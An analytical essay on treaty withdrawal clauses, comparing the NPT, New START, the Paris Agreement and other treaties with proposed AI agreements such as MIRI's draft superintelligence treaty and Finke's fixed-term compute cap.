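In *The Transformation of Europe* (1991), Joseph Weiler applied Hirschman's ideas of exit and voice to the Community's first two decades and argued that members gain influence when leaving becomes harder. He was mostly concerned with "selective exit", in which a state stays a member but avoids the rules it dislikes. He had earlier written about the legality of leaving the Community, but he thought economic ties already ruled out a complete departure, whatever the law allowed.

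The European Court of Justice made selective exit much harder in 1963 and 1964 by letting individuals rely on Community law in their national courts and ruling that this law overrode conflicting national laws.

Over the same period, governments took control of how the Community made its rules. France's 1965 boycott in effect gave each member a veto. National experts shaped the Commission's drafts, national ambassadors negotiated over them before the formal proposal, and committees of national officials supervised the results. The Commission became close to a secretariat. Weiler explains this by arguing that states insist on controlling the adoption of rules they can no longer ignore. He sees the same pattern in the United Nations, where a majority of the General Assembly can pass non-binding resolutions, but five states can veto the Security Council's binding decisions.

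Weiler calls the thesis tentative. He does not claim that the court's rulings provoked the French boycott, and he accepts that President de Gaulle's hostility to supranational power had a large effect of its own. His most direct evidence is two British government papers, from 1971 and 1975, that discuss the binding force of Community law alongside the power of member governments.

If Weiler is right, voice can grow without a right to leave, but more voice does not necessarily make mistakes easier to correct. A government with a veto can block the repeal of an old mistake as well as the adoption of a new one. Weiler notes that many people blamed the slow, heavy decision-making of those years for the Community's wider malaise. The farm policy kept producing surpluses of butter and grain well into the 1980s, while the governments that benefited from it resisted reform.

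Some scholars feared that Article 50 would weaken voice, meaning members' efforts to fix the European Union from within, because members could now leave instead. Ganderson and colleagues consider those fears overblown and suggest that the Union may even have become more cohesive after Britain left.

### Whether departures improve the treaty left behind

The United States, which paid a quarter of the International Labour Organization's budget, gave notice in 1975 that it would leave, complaining that the organization had become too political. The organization did not change enough during the two-year notice period, so the United States left in 1977. It returned in 1980, after reforms that President Carter judged sufficient.

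Schmidt (2024), in *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law*, tested whether this is typical. He used United Nations records to compare how often members reformed a treaty before and after a withdrawal, with treaties that no member had left as a comparison group. After a withdrawal, members made more reforms to that treaty but fewer to similar ones, and the decrease was larger than the increase.

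A small effect on many treaties can outweigh a large effect on one. In a hypothetical case where an exit leads to one extra reform of the treaty a state has left, but an average of 0.1 fewer reforms of each of 15 related treaties, the total falls by half a reform. Looking only at the abandoned treaty therefore overstates the benefit of leaving.

Schmidt counted reforms without judging their quality. A reform that helps the remaining members manage without the departed state's money counts as much as one that fixes the flaw that state complained about. The finding is therefore evidence that exit prompts change, but only weak evidence that exit corrects mistakes.

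Exit can also break a deadlock. Amending the Energy Charter Treaty requires unanimity among the members voting. IISD's *Energy Charter Treaty Reform* describes how the European Union tried from 2019 to align the treaty with its climate goals while many other members resisted. Negotiators agreed on a compromise text in 2022, but the Union's member governments could not agree to support it. The Union gave notice of withdrawal in June 2024, and that December the treaty's members adopted the new text. The Union still has obligations under the treaty, because existing investments keep their protection for 20 years.

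### Other ways to correct a treaty

Most treaties have other means of correction, which differ in who must agree and in what happens if nobody does.

| Method | Who decides | Result if nobody acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | One state | Treaty continues | May change nothing for the others |
| Amendment | All members or a large majority | Treaty continues unchanged | A few states can block it |
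| Review conference | Usually all members, by consensus | Treaty continues unchanged | Deadlock |
| Fixed term | The members that would renew it | Treaty ends | A sound treaty can lapse |
| Temporary escape clause | One state, within set limits | The obligation resumes | Unsuitable if a pause does lasting harm |

Trade law has the best-developed escape clauses. Under World Trade Organization rules, a government facing a damaging surge of imports can restrict them for up to four years, or eight with an extension. President George W. Bush used this power to put tariffs on steel in 2002. The organization's judges found that the conditions for using it had not been met, and Bush lifted the tariffs in December 2003. The United States remained a member throughout. The landmine convention has no such clause, and one would work badly there because mines laid during a pause would stay in the ground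 afterwards.

The NPT is very hard to amend, and nobody has ever done so. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of members, including all five recognized nuclear powers and every member on the IAEA's board, and then binds only the states that ratify it. The treaty did, however, begin with a fixed term, because Italy, West Germany and others were unwilling to renounce nuclear weapons permanently. Article X(2) required a conference after 25 years to decide, by majority, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

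At that conference, in New York in 1995, Indonesia and several other non-aligned states proposed renewable 25-year periods, which would have given non-nuclear states regular leverage over the nuclear powers. Supporters of a permanent treaty feared that each renewal would put the treaty at risk and encourage states to keep open the option of building nuclear weapons. More than 100 states sponsored indefinite extension, and on 11 May the conference adopted it without a vote. In return, the non-nuclear members got stronger review conferences, a promise to complete a nuclear test ban by 1996 and a resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

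The decision ended the members' chance to let the treaty lapse together, but each member kept its right to withdraw. Consistent with Weiler's thesis, states that gave up a way out demanded more voice, though they got only a weak form of it. Negotiators finished the test ban in 1996, but it has never come into force, and the Middle East zone has not been created. Four of the six review conferences since 1995 have ended without an agreed document.

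Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes from the last three failures that the conferences should not focus on regional issues. That may not be enough, because Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds continuing divisions over the treaty's three main subjects: disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

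New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, shows the opposite risk. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads for ten years, with one extension of up to five. Both governments used the extension in 2021, so the treaty had to end on 5 February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, but in September 2025 it offered to keep to the limits for another year, without verification. President Trump said this "sounds like a good idea to me", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, but his government apparently never replied.

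Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the United States wants a new, more modern treaty in place of New START. American officials had long objected that New START did not cover China or limit Russia's shorter-range weapons. These may be real flaws, but the treaty's expiry removed its limits without fixing either flaw. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" and would take a long time, according to DeCamp (2026) in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*. By December, the Arms Control Association reported, China, Russia and the United States were planning to discuss nuclear risk reduction, a much more modest aim than a treaty.

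A fixed term forces the members to reconsider the treaty, but it ends the useful parts along with the mistaken ones, so it works best when the members can agree on a successor in time.

### The United States and the Paris Agreement

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, and the first exit was easy to reverse. It took effect on 4 November 2020, and President Biden accepted the agreement again on his first day in office, according to Harvard Law School. American membership resumed on 19 February 2021, after 107 days outside.

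President Trump gave notice again in January 2025. The official notification, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), gives 27 January 2026 as the date the exit took effect. The agreement's three-year minimum stay did not delay him because it had ended in February 2024. If a president rejoins at the start of a four-year term, the three years will always end before a successor takes office, so the rule does not stop the United States from leaving after each change of party.

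The second departure will be harder to reverse. On 27 February 2026 the United States also gave notice that it was leaving the 1992 climate convention. That exit takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). Only parties to the convention can join the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin both. American lawyers disagree about whether the Senate, which approved the convention in 1992, would have to vote on it again.

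The United States currently has no official role in the climate talks and sent no delegation to the November 2026 conference in Antalya, Turkey, but Democratic lawmakers, governors and former officials went anyway. Volcovici (2026), in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*, reports their promise that the country would return "with humility". Berwyn (2026), in *Democrats Signal US Return to Global Climate Talks*, reports that members of Congress said they hoped to rebuild its credibility. Democrats had just won control of Congress, but the president decides whether to rejoin, and the next one takes office in January 2029.

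Neither exit seems to have corrected a mistake. Trump objected to the American emissions target and to payments to poorer countries, but the agreement lets each country choose its own target and has no penalty for missing it. His government could have dropped the target and stopped the payments without leaving. The other members have not amended the agreement to address his complaints.

Rejoining the Paris Agreement does not undo the effects of the United States having left it. Carbon dioxide emitted in the meantime stays in the atmosphere for centuries, although domestic policy probably affects American emissions more than membership does. Other governments also have less reason to rely on an American promise that may last only four years.

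### Permanent mistakes and irreversible exits

Most mistaken treaties eventually end even without a withdrawal clause, because governments stop complying or the states enforcing them lose power or interest. A mistaken agreement is hardest to correct when enforcement is strong enough to prevent this, a situation that writers on the long-term future call lock-in. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord counts as a permanent catastrophe a world that willingly gives up all further technological progress and so never learns to protect itself from natural disasters. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could preserve an institution's goals exactly and enforce them for millions of years.

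A right to leave seems most valuable here, since one departing state could show the others what they were missing. It is also least dependable here, because it works only if the enforcers respect it. Soviet republics had a constitutional right to secede, but when Lithuania declared independence in March 1990, Moscow imposed an economic blockade and passed a law that required a two-thirds referendum vote and a transition of up to five years before a republic could leave.

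In the opposite case, the agreement is sound and abandoning it would do irreversible harm. If a state left the Biological Weapons Convention and released an engineered virus, rejoining would not stop the virus from spreading. The convention still lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that its supreme interests are in jeopardy. William MacAskill makes a related argument in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), that people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse and more complete lock-in later.

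Being able to leave such an agreement later is a good reason for members to stay for now. Suppose that a mistaken agreement would do them 1 unit of harm a year for a century, that abandoning a sound one would do 100 units of permanent harm, and that in five years they will know which kind they have. If they wait and the agreement proves to be a mistake, they suffer only 5 units of harm. They should therefore leave now only if they are more than 95 percent sure that it is a mistake. If this were their last chance to leave, staying in a mistaken agreement would do them the full 100 units of harm, so they should leave if they thought it was more likely than not a mistake.

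A single government may decide differently. If it bore all the burdens of the agreement but only a tenth of the harm from abandoning it, it would leave once it was about 67 percent sure that the agreement was a mistake. A self-judging right to withdraw is therefore a poor way to correct this kind of agreement, because the state that decides would escape most of the harm.

The members could instead decide together at fixed intervals whether to continue the agreement, as the NPT's members did in 1995. The drafters would then have to settle what happens if the vote is inconclusive. If the agreement continues by default, the states that benefit from a mistake can keep it in force. If the agreement lapses by default, a few states can end a sound agreement by refusing to renew it, and the harm would be permanent.

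## What AI agreements and draft treaties say about leaving

Drafters of AI agreements also have to choose between letting each state decide for itself whether to leave and having the members decide together. The first treaty on AI lets any member withdraw, and the withdrawal takes effect within about four months of notice. Researchers have drafted much stricter terms for agreements that would limit the most powerful AI systems.

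### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Parties must ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 35 allows any party to denounce the convention "at any time", without giving a reason (Council of Europe, 2024). A three-month period begins when the Council's Secretary General receives the notice, and the exit takes effect on the first day of the month after that period ends. The wait is therefore between three and four months. For example, a notice received on 10 March would take effect on 1 July.

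A state that joins after the convention is in force waits the same period before it is bound. The Council of Europe used the same formula in its 2001 convention on cybercrime.

A government would rarely need to leave the convention to build more powerful AI. The convention does not cover national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, and mostly leaves out research on systems not yet available for use. A party can also change how it treats private companies without leaving. On joining, it declares whether it will apply the convention's principles to them directly or take "other appropriate measures", and it may amend that declaration at any time.

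Nobody can use Article 35 yet, because the convention comes into force only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three of the Council's member states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, among them the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. Only the European Union had ratified it, in May. The convention still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states, since the Union is not a member state of the Council. Even if all four came in December, the convention could not enter into force before April 2027. Until it is in force, a signatory that changes its mind can announce that it will not ratify, as the United States did with the International Criminal Court's statute in 2002.

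### Why declarations have no exit clause

A withdrawal clause releases a state from legal duties. A political declaration creates no legal duties, so it needs no withdrawal clause. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November 2026, is a political declaration. A signatory that stopped following it would break a promise but not international law, and would not have to give notice. Companies can sign such a declaration, although they cannot become parties to a treaty between states.

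These declarations are often worded cautiously. In the statement from an earlier Paris summit in February 2025, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the participants "note the voluntary commitments" launched at previous summits in Britain and South Korea.

A government can leave a political commitment very quickly. The United States regarded the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a political commitment, and stopped taking part on the day in May 2018 when President Trump announced the withdrawal. The other governments had no notice period to prepare.

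### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. A paper by four of its staff, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks" until someone can build it safely, which might take decades.

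The agreement limits the computation anyone may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (a computer's basic arithmetic steps). Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit.

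Members would also have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a group that stayed below the cluster limit could not easily break the training limit in secret.

Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration and includes a self-judging supreme-interests clause almost identical to the NPT's. A departing state must give twelve months' notice to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run the inspections. Unlike the NPT, Article XV does not require the notice to describe the events that prompted the withdrawal. The Outer Space Treaty also requires a year's notice, but the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has the same supreme-interests test, requires only 90 days.

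The departing state's duties during those twelve months are much more unusual. It must help the agency and the coalition's Executive Council certify that after leaving it "will be unable to develop, train, post-train, or deploy dangerous AI systems". (Post-training is further training of a finished model.) It must place all its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment under control approved by the council, or make them permanently inoperable. South Korea, for example, would have to give up the equipment in its advanced chip factories, although chips are its largest export. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties "go beyond what we readily find in the historical record".

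The purpose is to prevent breakout. The agreement lets a member state keep its chips because inspectors can check how it uses them, but the inspections end once the state leaves. A state without chips would first have to learn to make them, which is slow and hard to hide.

Article XV does not make departure conditional on the certificate. A state that refused to give up its chips would apparently still leave after twelve months, but it would have broken the agreement while it was a member. Other members could then use Article XII, which authorizes "Protective Actions" against anyone trying to build superintelligence, including states that have left or never joined. These range from cyber sabotage to the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. States should normally try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council first. According to Article XV, the departing state's cooperation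 will help the others avoid using Article XII.

The legal basis for such strikes is doubtful. The United Nations Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, and it prevails over other treaties. The drafters rely on self-defence, which they extend to pre-emptive action against a project that has not yet produced anything dangerous. Many international lawyers would reject that extension.

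Other members could object to a withdrawal but not veto it. Any member may raise a concern about another member's conduct, and that member must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If the Executive Council then finds a violation, it can call for sanctions, require the member to give up hardware or recommend Protective Actions.

The United States and China would be the council's first members, and the terms would be harder to enforce against either of them. The council needs consensus to order a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Article 50 excludes a departing member from the others' discussions, but Article XV has no such rule, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own site while it was leaving.

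Scher and colleagues also describe stronger barriers to leaving that they left out. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips. Chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep working. Members could also place their most important data centres in third countries, where others could confiscate them if the owner left.

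The drafters do not insist on the details of Article XV, and one of them told a reader online that they had no particular expertise in this area and little confidence in the withdrawal terms. The same drafter expected few states to want to leave, because members would have chips to run existing AI models, while outsiders would be denied chips or risk having their projects disrupted.

### The earlier draft published with a book

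An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by the Institute's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The annotations describe the draft as illustrative and its authors as "not well-versed in international law". The draft's withdrawal article has the same test, twelve-month period and duty to give up chips.

The two agreements differ mainly in who supervises a withdrawal. Under the book's draft, a new International Superintelligence Agency would do so. The agency's Executive Council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, and could order a challenge inspection by majority vote, so a departing superpower could not block one alone. The Institute's later agreement lets members of the Executive Council take part in the certification, which gives the United States and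 China a direct role.

The two texts also differ on amendments, which affects how useful a right to leave is. Any member can block an amendment under the book's draft, but under the later agreement the Executive Council can amend the text by consensus among its own members. A member outside the Council that disliked a new rule could not veto it, and could escape it only by leaving and surrendering its chips. Huysmans described a right to leave as a substitute for a veto, but a state can hardly use it that way if leaving means losing a major industry.

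The book's draft also requires a member to get the agency's approval before buying chip-making equipment, and approval depends partly on how likely the agency thinks the member is to leave the treaty. This resembles the export conditions that Goldschmidt wanted nuclear suppliers to impose, but it would screen buyers in advance instead of restricting what they could do with the equipment after leaving.

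### Finke's fixed term

In a July 2026 paper, Finke, a researcher at ETH Zurich, starts from less favourable assumptions. Finke assumes that NATO's members and China have agreed to cap the computation used to train AI, but that some countries with weaker AI industries have stayed out. In this scenario, members cannot switch off each other's chips, and a state that breaks the agreement mainly risks its reputation.

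Finke focuses more on how the limits should end than on how one state should leave. The paper grades possible conditions for relaxing the limits on four criteria. In order of importance, these are whether the condition accurately tracks the danger, how much sovereignty it leaves to states, whether members can verify it, and whether earlier treaties offer a good precedent. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it is inaccurate because the danger may outlast it. Companies could also spend the last months preparing for the limits to end. Only progress in preparedness, which includes safety research and society's ability to withstand shocks, scores high on accuracy, but nobody has settled how to measure preparedness.

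The recommendation combines the two. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for raising the cap. These would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the members could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

Finke bases this on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed its members to research and left binding limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Because AI develops much faster, Finke would impose the limits at once and leave the conditions for lifting them until later. A member that wanted to escape the limits might not need to withdraw, since it could wait out the five years and refuse an extension. To reduce this risk, Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen group of members could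 be enough for an extension.

A member could leave earlier, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events required it. Finke derives this figure from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has acquired enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre for them. According to figures from the research group Epoch AI that Finke consulted in April 2026, the fastest completed frontier data centre took about four months to build. The fastest planned data centre of one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, would take twelve months, but Finke uses the shorter time.

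If the outsider began building on 1 January, it would finish on 1 May. A member that gave four months' notice on 1 January would also be free of the cap on 1 May, but with twelve months' notice it would remain under the cap for another eight months. Four months' notice would leave the member no time to discover the construction and decide what to do if it wanted to be free by 1 May, although the outsider would also need time to train its model.

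The result depends on the cap. Finke assumes one about equal to the computation that one large American data centre contributes to training a leading model. Under the Institute's much lower limit, an outsider wouldn't need a large data centre, because 1,000 H100s at half speed would perform 10²⁴ operations in just over three weeks. No practical notice period could be that short. The Institute can still ask for twelve months' notice because members of its treaty would respond to a dangerous outsider by denying it chips or attacking its data centres, while members of Finke's agreement can only try to stay ahead of it.

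A four-month notice period is one month longer than the NPT's three, which Finke's appendix mistakenly gives as six. It is shorter than most notice periods in the sample Koremenos and Nau studied.

Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement could realistically develop frontier AI, since the main reason for the clause would be gone. In support, the paper cites the disputes over withdrawals from the NPT and the ABM Treaty and the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. The naval treaty is an awkward example because Japan used its exit clause, but it is a precedent for a long period without exit, since no power could leave before the end of 1936.

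Without a withdrawal clause, a member could still try to leave by citing a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks a likely example would be the emergence of an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But the change must be unforeseen, and negotiators who left out the clause because they saw no capable outsider would probably have discussed whether one might emerge.

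### The terms compared

Finke does not propose any special duties for a departing state, and leaves open what should happen if other members consider its reasons inadequate.

| | Reason required | Notice | Duties on leaving | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | None | 3 to 4 months | None | Nobody has a formal role |
| Paris Call | None | None | None | Nobody has a formal role |
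| Institute's agreement | Supreme interests in jeopardy, as judged by the departing state | 12 months | Give up or disable large chip clusters and chip-making equipment | Any member, to a council first made up of the United States and China |
| Book's draft treaty | Supreme interests in jeopardy, as judged by the departing state | 12 months | Give up or disable large chip clusters and chip-making equipment | Any member, to a council of 15 states |
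| Finke's proposal | Extraordinary events | 4 months | None proposed | Left open |

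## Whether an agreement to limit AI should let states leave

The drafts differ on withdrawal partly because Finke worries about an outsider overtaking the members, while Scher and colleagues worry about anyone building superintelligence too early. If a member leaves openly and the others have time to resume their own work, nobody gains an unfair lead. But the result is a race, which Scher and colleagues want to prevent.

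### Four positions

An agreement could deny its members the right to leave. One government's mistake with superintelligence might be irreversible for everyone, so on this view no government should be able to free itself from the limits. Members would also have less reason to prepare in secret for each other's departure. Few writers support such a rule, and Finke would do so only if there were no capable outsiders. The physicist Anthony Aguirre has argued for never building AI beyond certain levels, and Finke infers that an agreement based on his position would have no provision for ending.

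The usual alternative is to let states leave after giving notice. Governments are likely to change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects, so Finke expects them to prefer an agreement with a plausible way out. A government that wants to leave but cannot do so lawfully may cheat, whereas one that gives notice warns the others. The Council of Europe's convention and Finke's proposal both include a right to leave on notice.

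Scher and colleagues propose that a state give up its dangerous capacity before leaving, because inspectors could not check how it used its chips afterwards.

Under a fixed term, the members decide together, on a known date, whether the danger has passed. Finke's five-year agreement is one example. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarizes "Plan A", a plan by the forecasting group AI Futures Project that implies a fixed term. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI matched top human experts, and restart in 2040.

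### Whether states would join without a way out

If the agreement did not let states leave, the governments that matter most might refuse to join. American negotiators feared that the Senate would reject the 1963 test ban unless the United States could leave it, and limits on AI would restrict a much more valuable technology.

Governments that strongly fear AI could be less demanding about the terms of an agreement. Finke points out that NPT members accepted international inspections, an unprecedented intrusion, because they thought nuclear war an unacceptable risk. But a right to leave outlasts the government that negotiated it, and a later government may be less afraid.

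The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has a plan that relies on rewarding members and penalizing outsiders. Members would have access to supervised computing clusters, and richer members would help poorer ones with the cost of monitoring. Outsiders would get no advanced chips, and members would block imports of their AI services. This might well persuade a small country to join, and a right to leave would be of little use to it if leaving brought these penalties. It would not work on the United States or China, because the plan needs both of them to apply the pressure. They would have to join willingly, and probably neither would do so without a right to leave.

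### How fast a breakout could be

An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might use 40 percent of that. A state with 100,000 of these chips could therefore perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. In about seven hours, it would pass the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues propose. A run of 10²⁷ operations, about 250 times what DeepSeek-R1 needed, would take about 290 days.

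| H100-class chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | About 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 290 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 29 days |

What happens to a state's chips during the notice period matters more than the length of the period. Suppose the state with 100,000 chips gives twelve months' notice on 1 January. If inspectors watch the chips all year, the state cannot start the larger run until the following January, and it finishes that October. With four months' notice, it would finish eight months earlier. But if it expels the inspectors on the day it gives notice, it finishes in October of the first year, before the notice period ends. This is a realistic worry, since the United States and Russia both suspended the INF Treaty during its notice period. If the state instead gives up 99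 percent of its chips before leaving, the same run would take 79 years.

Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would need, so these figures show only how soon a state could complete a run of a given size. The state would also need data, researchers and good methods. Newer chips would shorten all the times in the table.

Better methods would also shorten these times. According to a 2024 estimate cited by Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a result that takes 290 days now would take 96 days a year later, 32 days after two years and little more than one day after five. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2. A similar gain would reduce 290 days to 40. The agreement would ban research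 of this kind, but these reductions could happen if the ban failed. They may also happen faster than these figures suggest, because AI systems that help with AI research would speed up progress.

If China left the agreement, its lag in AI would give the United States some protection. Finke puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones, and Scher and colleagues put them about six months behind. If better American methods explained the whole seven months, China would need about 1.9 times as much computation for the same result. With an equal number of chips, it would take 550 days to match what the United States could do in 290. But China could copy American methods, and if the United States left instead, the gap would put China at a disadvantage.

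### Whether the others could detect and answer it

Gan, an economist, models a leader that has paused and a follower, six months behind, that secretly continues. The follower needs twelve months to catch up, because it makes much of its progress by copying the leader and has less left to copy as it gets closer. But Gan assumes that each country's computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret project that began later would catch up faster. It would need 8.6 months if it began one year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it began after two years. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need 4.4 months even if it began when the pause did.

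An agreement could slow this change by limiting chip production as well as training. Scher and colleagues considered banning new chips but decided against it. They think inspectors can monitor the chips, and they do not want to lose the benefits of using them.

Imperfect monitoring can deter cheating. In Gan's example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both sides pause, 3.2 if its own breakout succeeds, and 1 if the other side finds out in time and both race. With a 32 percent chance of discovery, a breakout has an average payoff of about 2.5, no more than complying. A country that tried it would still succeed about two times in three.

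As the time to respond shrinks, monitoring costs more because inspectors must work faster to keep the same chance of discovery. Each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so it will pay no more than that for monitoring. The necessary monitoring costs 0.86 at the start but 1.80 after two years. Cooperation stops being worthwhile after about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much. These inputs are illustrative, but the pause in Plan A would last 60 months. If the pause outlasted the gains from it, a ban on leaving would have to bind two countries that both wanted to leave.

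Gan's model also gives a reason to keep each term short. A secret project cannot overtake the leader if the pause is due to end and the leader is due to resume work before the project could catch up. By that reasoning, a term should last less than twelve months at the start and less than 5.7 months after two years, so Finke's five years is much too long. But a vote every few months would give members frequent chances to let a sound agreement lapse.

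Large training runs are the easiest activity to detect, because they need thousands of specialized chips in one place and a lot of electricity. Research is harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. They concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers and an unusual approach might go unnoticed.

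Training a new model is also easier to detect than using an existing one for forbidden research. Scher and colleagues thought this mattered little in August 2025, when it was not obvious that existing models could speed up work on superintelligence much. Models have become far more capable since, so inspectors would now also have to monitor how states use them.

### Whether outsiders could overtake the members

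The best argument for a quick exit is that a country outside the agreement might be about to overtake its members. MIRI considers this unlikely if the United States, China and their close allies all join. American companies design most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the processors, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the smallest circuits. Three companies supply most of the memory the chips need. An outsider could not easily replace this supply chain, and the chips it already had would wear out or become obsolete.

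Scher and colleagues expect that, without enforcement against outsiders, the next country would catch up with the United States and China in perhaps a couple of years. Even then, members would probably have longer to react than Finke's scenario allows, because they could watch the outsider accumulate chips before it built a data centre.

States outside the agreement could become more dangerous if researchers moved there to escape the restrictions, or if a member secretly placed its own projects there. Better methods would also reduce the number of chips these states needed. After five more years of progress at the rate estimated in 2024, 1,000 chips would do the work of 243,000 today. But MIRI thinks a state with few chips would need many years of research to cancel out the members' advantage. The risk from outsiders is therefore a good reason to include an emergency exit, but a weak reason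 to let members leave in as little as four months.

### If the limits are mistaken or the enforcers abuse them

Scher and colleagues set a low ceiling on the scale of AI training because nobody knows what scale is dangerous. If the ceiling is too cautious, the world could lose decades of useful AI. The limits could also change after a member joined. MIRI explains that the agreement's technical body could change them immediately if delay would be a security risk, unless the governing council objected.

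People would also try to influence the decision to lift the limits. Finke expects companies to work to meet the official conditions whether or not AI had become safer. Someone who wanted the limits to stay could deliberately cause AI accidents.

One state's departure is a poor way to correct such mistakes. Finke gives withdrawal for extraordinary events a low score for accuracy, because a departure is weak evidence of whether AI has become safe. A joint decision at the end of a fixed term should be better informed, but the term may end too soon. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially and still not be enough.

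How much a pause achieves depends on what follows it. In Gan's simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. It falls to 27 percent with a joint pause of 12 months and to 7 percent with one of 24 months, because safety research continues during the pause. But this assumes that the first country to finish afterwards removes the danger from both projects. If each project runs to completion, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79 percent. A fixed-term agreement should therefore cover both when and how its members resume development.

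Leaving would offer little protection against abuse by the enforcers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse the powers to centralize AI infrastructure, monitor training and track researchers. They respond that without an agreement, one to ten people might control superintelligence.

The draft forbids members to use an attack on an AI project as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government. The attacker must publicly explain its purpose, and the council reviews its actions. But the council's first members would be the United States and China, the two states most able to carry out such attacks. Because the draft also allows force against states that have left, a state that feared abuse would be no safer outside the agreement. An independent review of the use of force would help it more than an exit clause.

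### Disarming a state before it leaves

Taking away a departing state's chips protects the others much better than a longer notice period. It also removes most reasons to leave, because the state would escape the inspections, the research bans and its share of the costs but have no chips and no easy way to replace them. A government that wants more powerful AI would have a right to leave in name only. This is more or less what Scher and colleagues intend, since they say the agreement needs "barriers to withdrawal".

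The rule is easier to justify for chips that a state bought as a member than for those it already owned. Other members would have sold it the chips because it accepted inspections, so they might demand them back if it left, much as a nuclear supplier might demand the return of a reactor. But a rule limited to such purchases would let the United States leave with a very large stock of chips. Factories matter more in the long run, because AI chips last only a few years and a factory can keep making new ones. Scher and colleagues would therefore let members buy chips from one another by default, but not the equipment to make them.

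The draft's main weakness is enforcement. It relies on twelve months of cooperation from a government that has already decided to leave. The other members could probably compel a small state to disarm, but nobody could safely compel the United States or China, because both have nuclear weapons and an attack on their data centres could start a war.

The others could threaten to resume their own development instead. Gan finds that this threat is credible only if the position a country would regain is worth the added cost and danger. That holds for the milder risks in Gan's main example, but if a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather stay paused and let the other country go ahead. The threat then works only after about six months of safety research have made racing survivable enough. The people most worried about AI therefore have the least reason to rely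 on this threat. MIRI warns that members with their own chips might abandon the agreement and join the race if they were unsure they could stop a rival from rushing to build superintelligence.

Switches that let the United States and China shut down each other's chips would make enforcement less dependent on war. If one country left and refused to disarm, the other could disable its clusters, but it would have to expect the same in return. That prospect would discourage both countries from leaving and from using the switches in unrelated disputes. They would have to install the switches at the start, because a government planning to leave would not agree to them. But Scher and colleagues think that owners could probably bypass current remote controls, so inspectors would have to stay on site until better ones exist.

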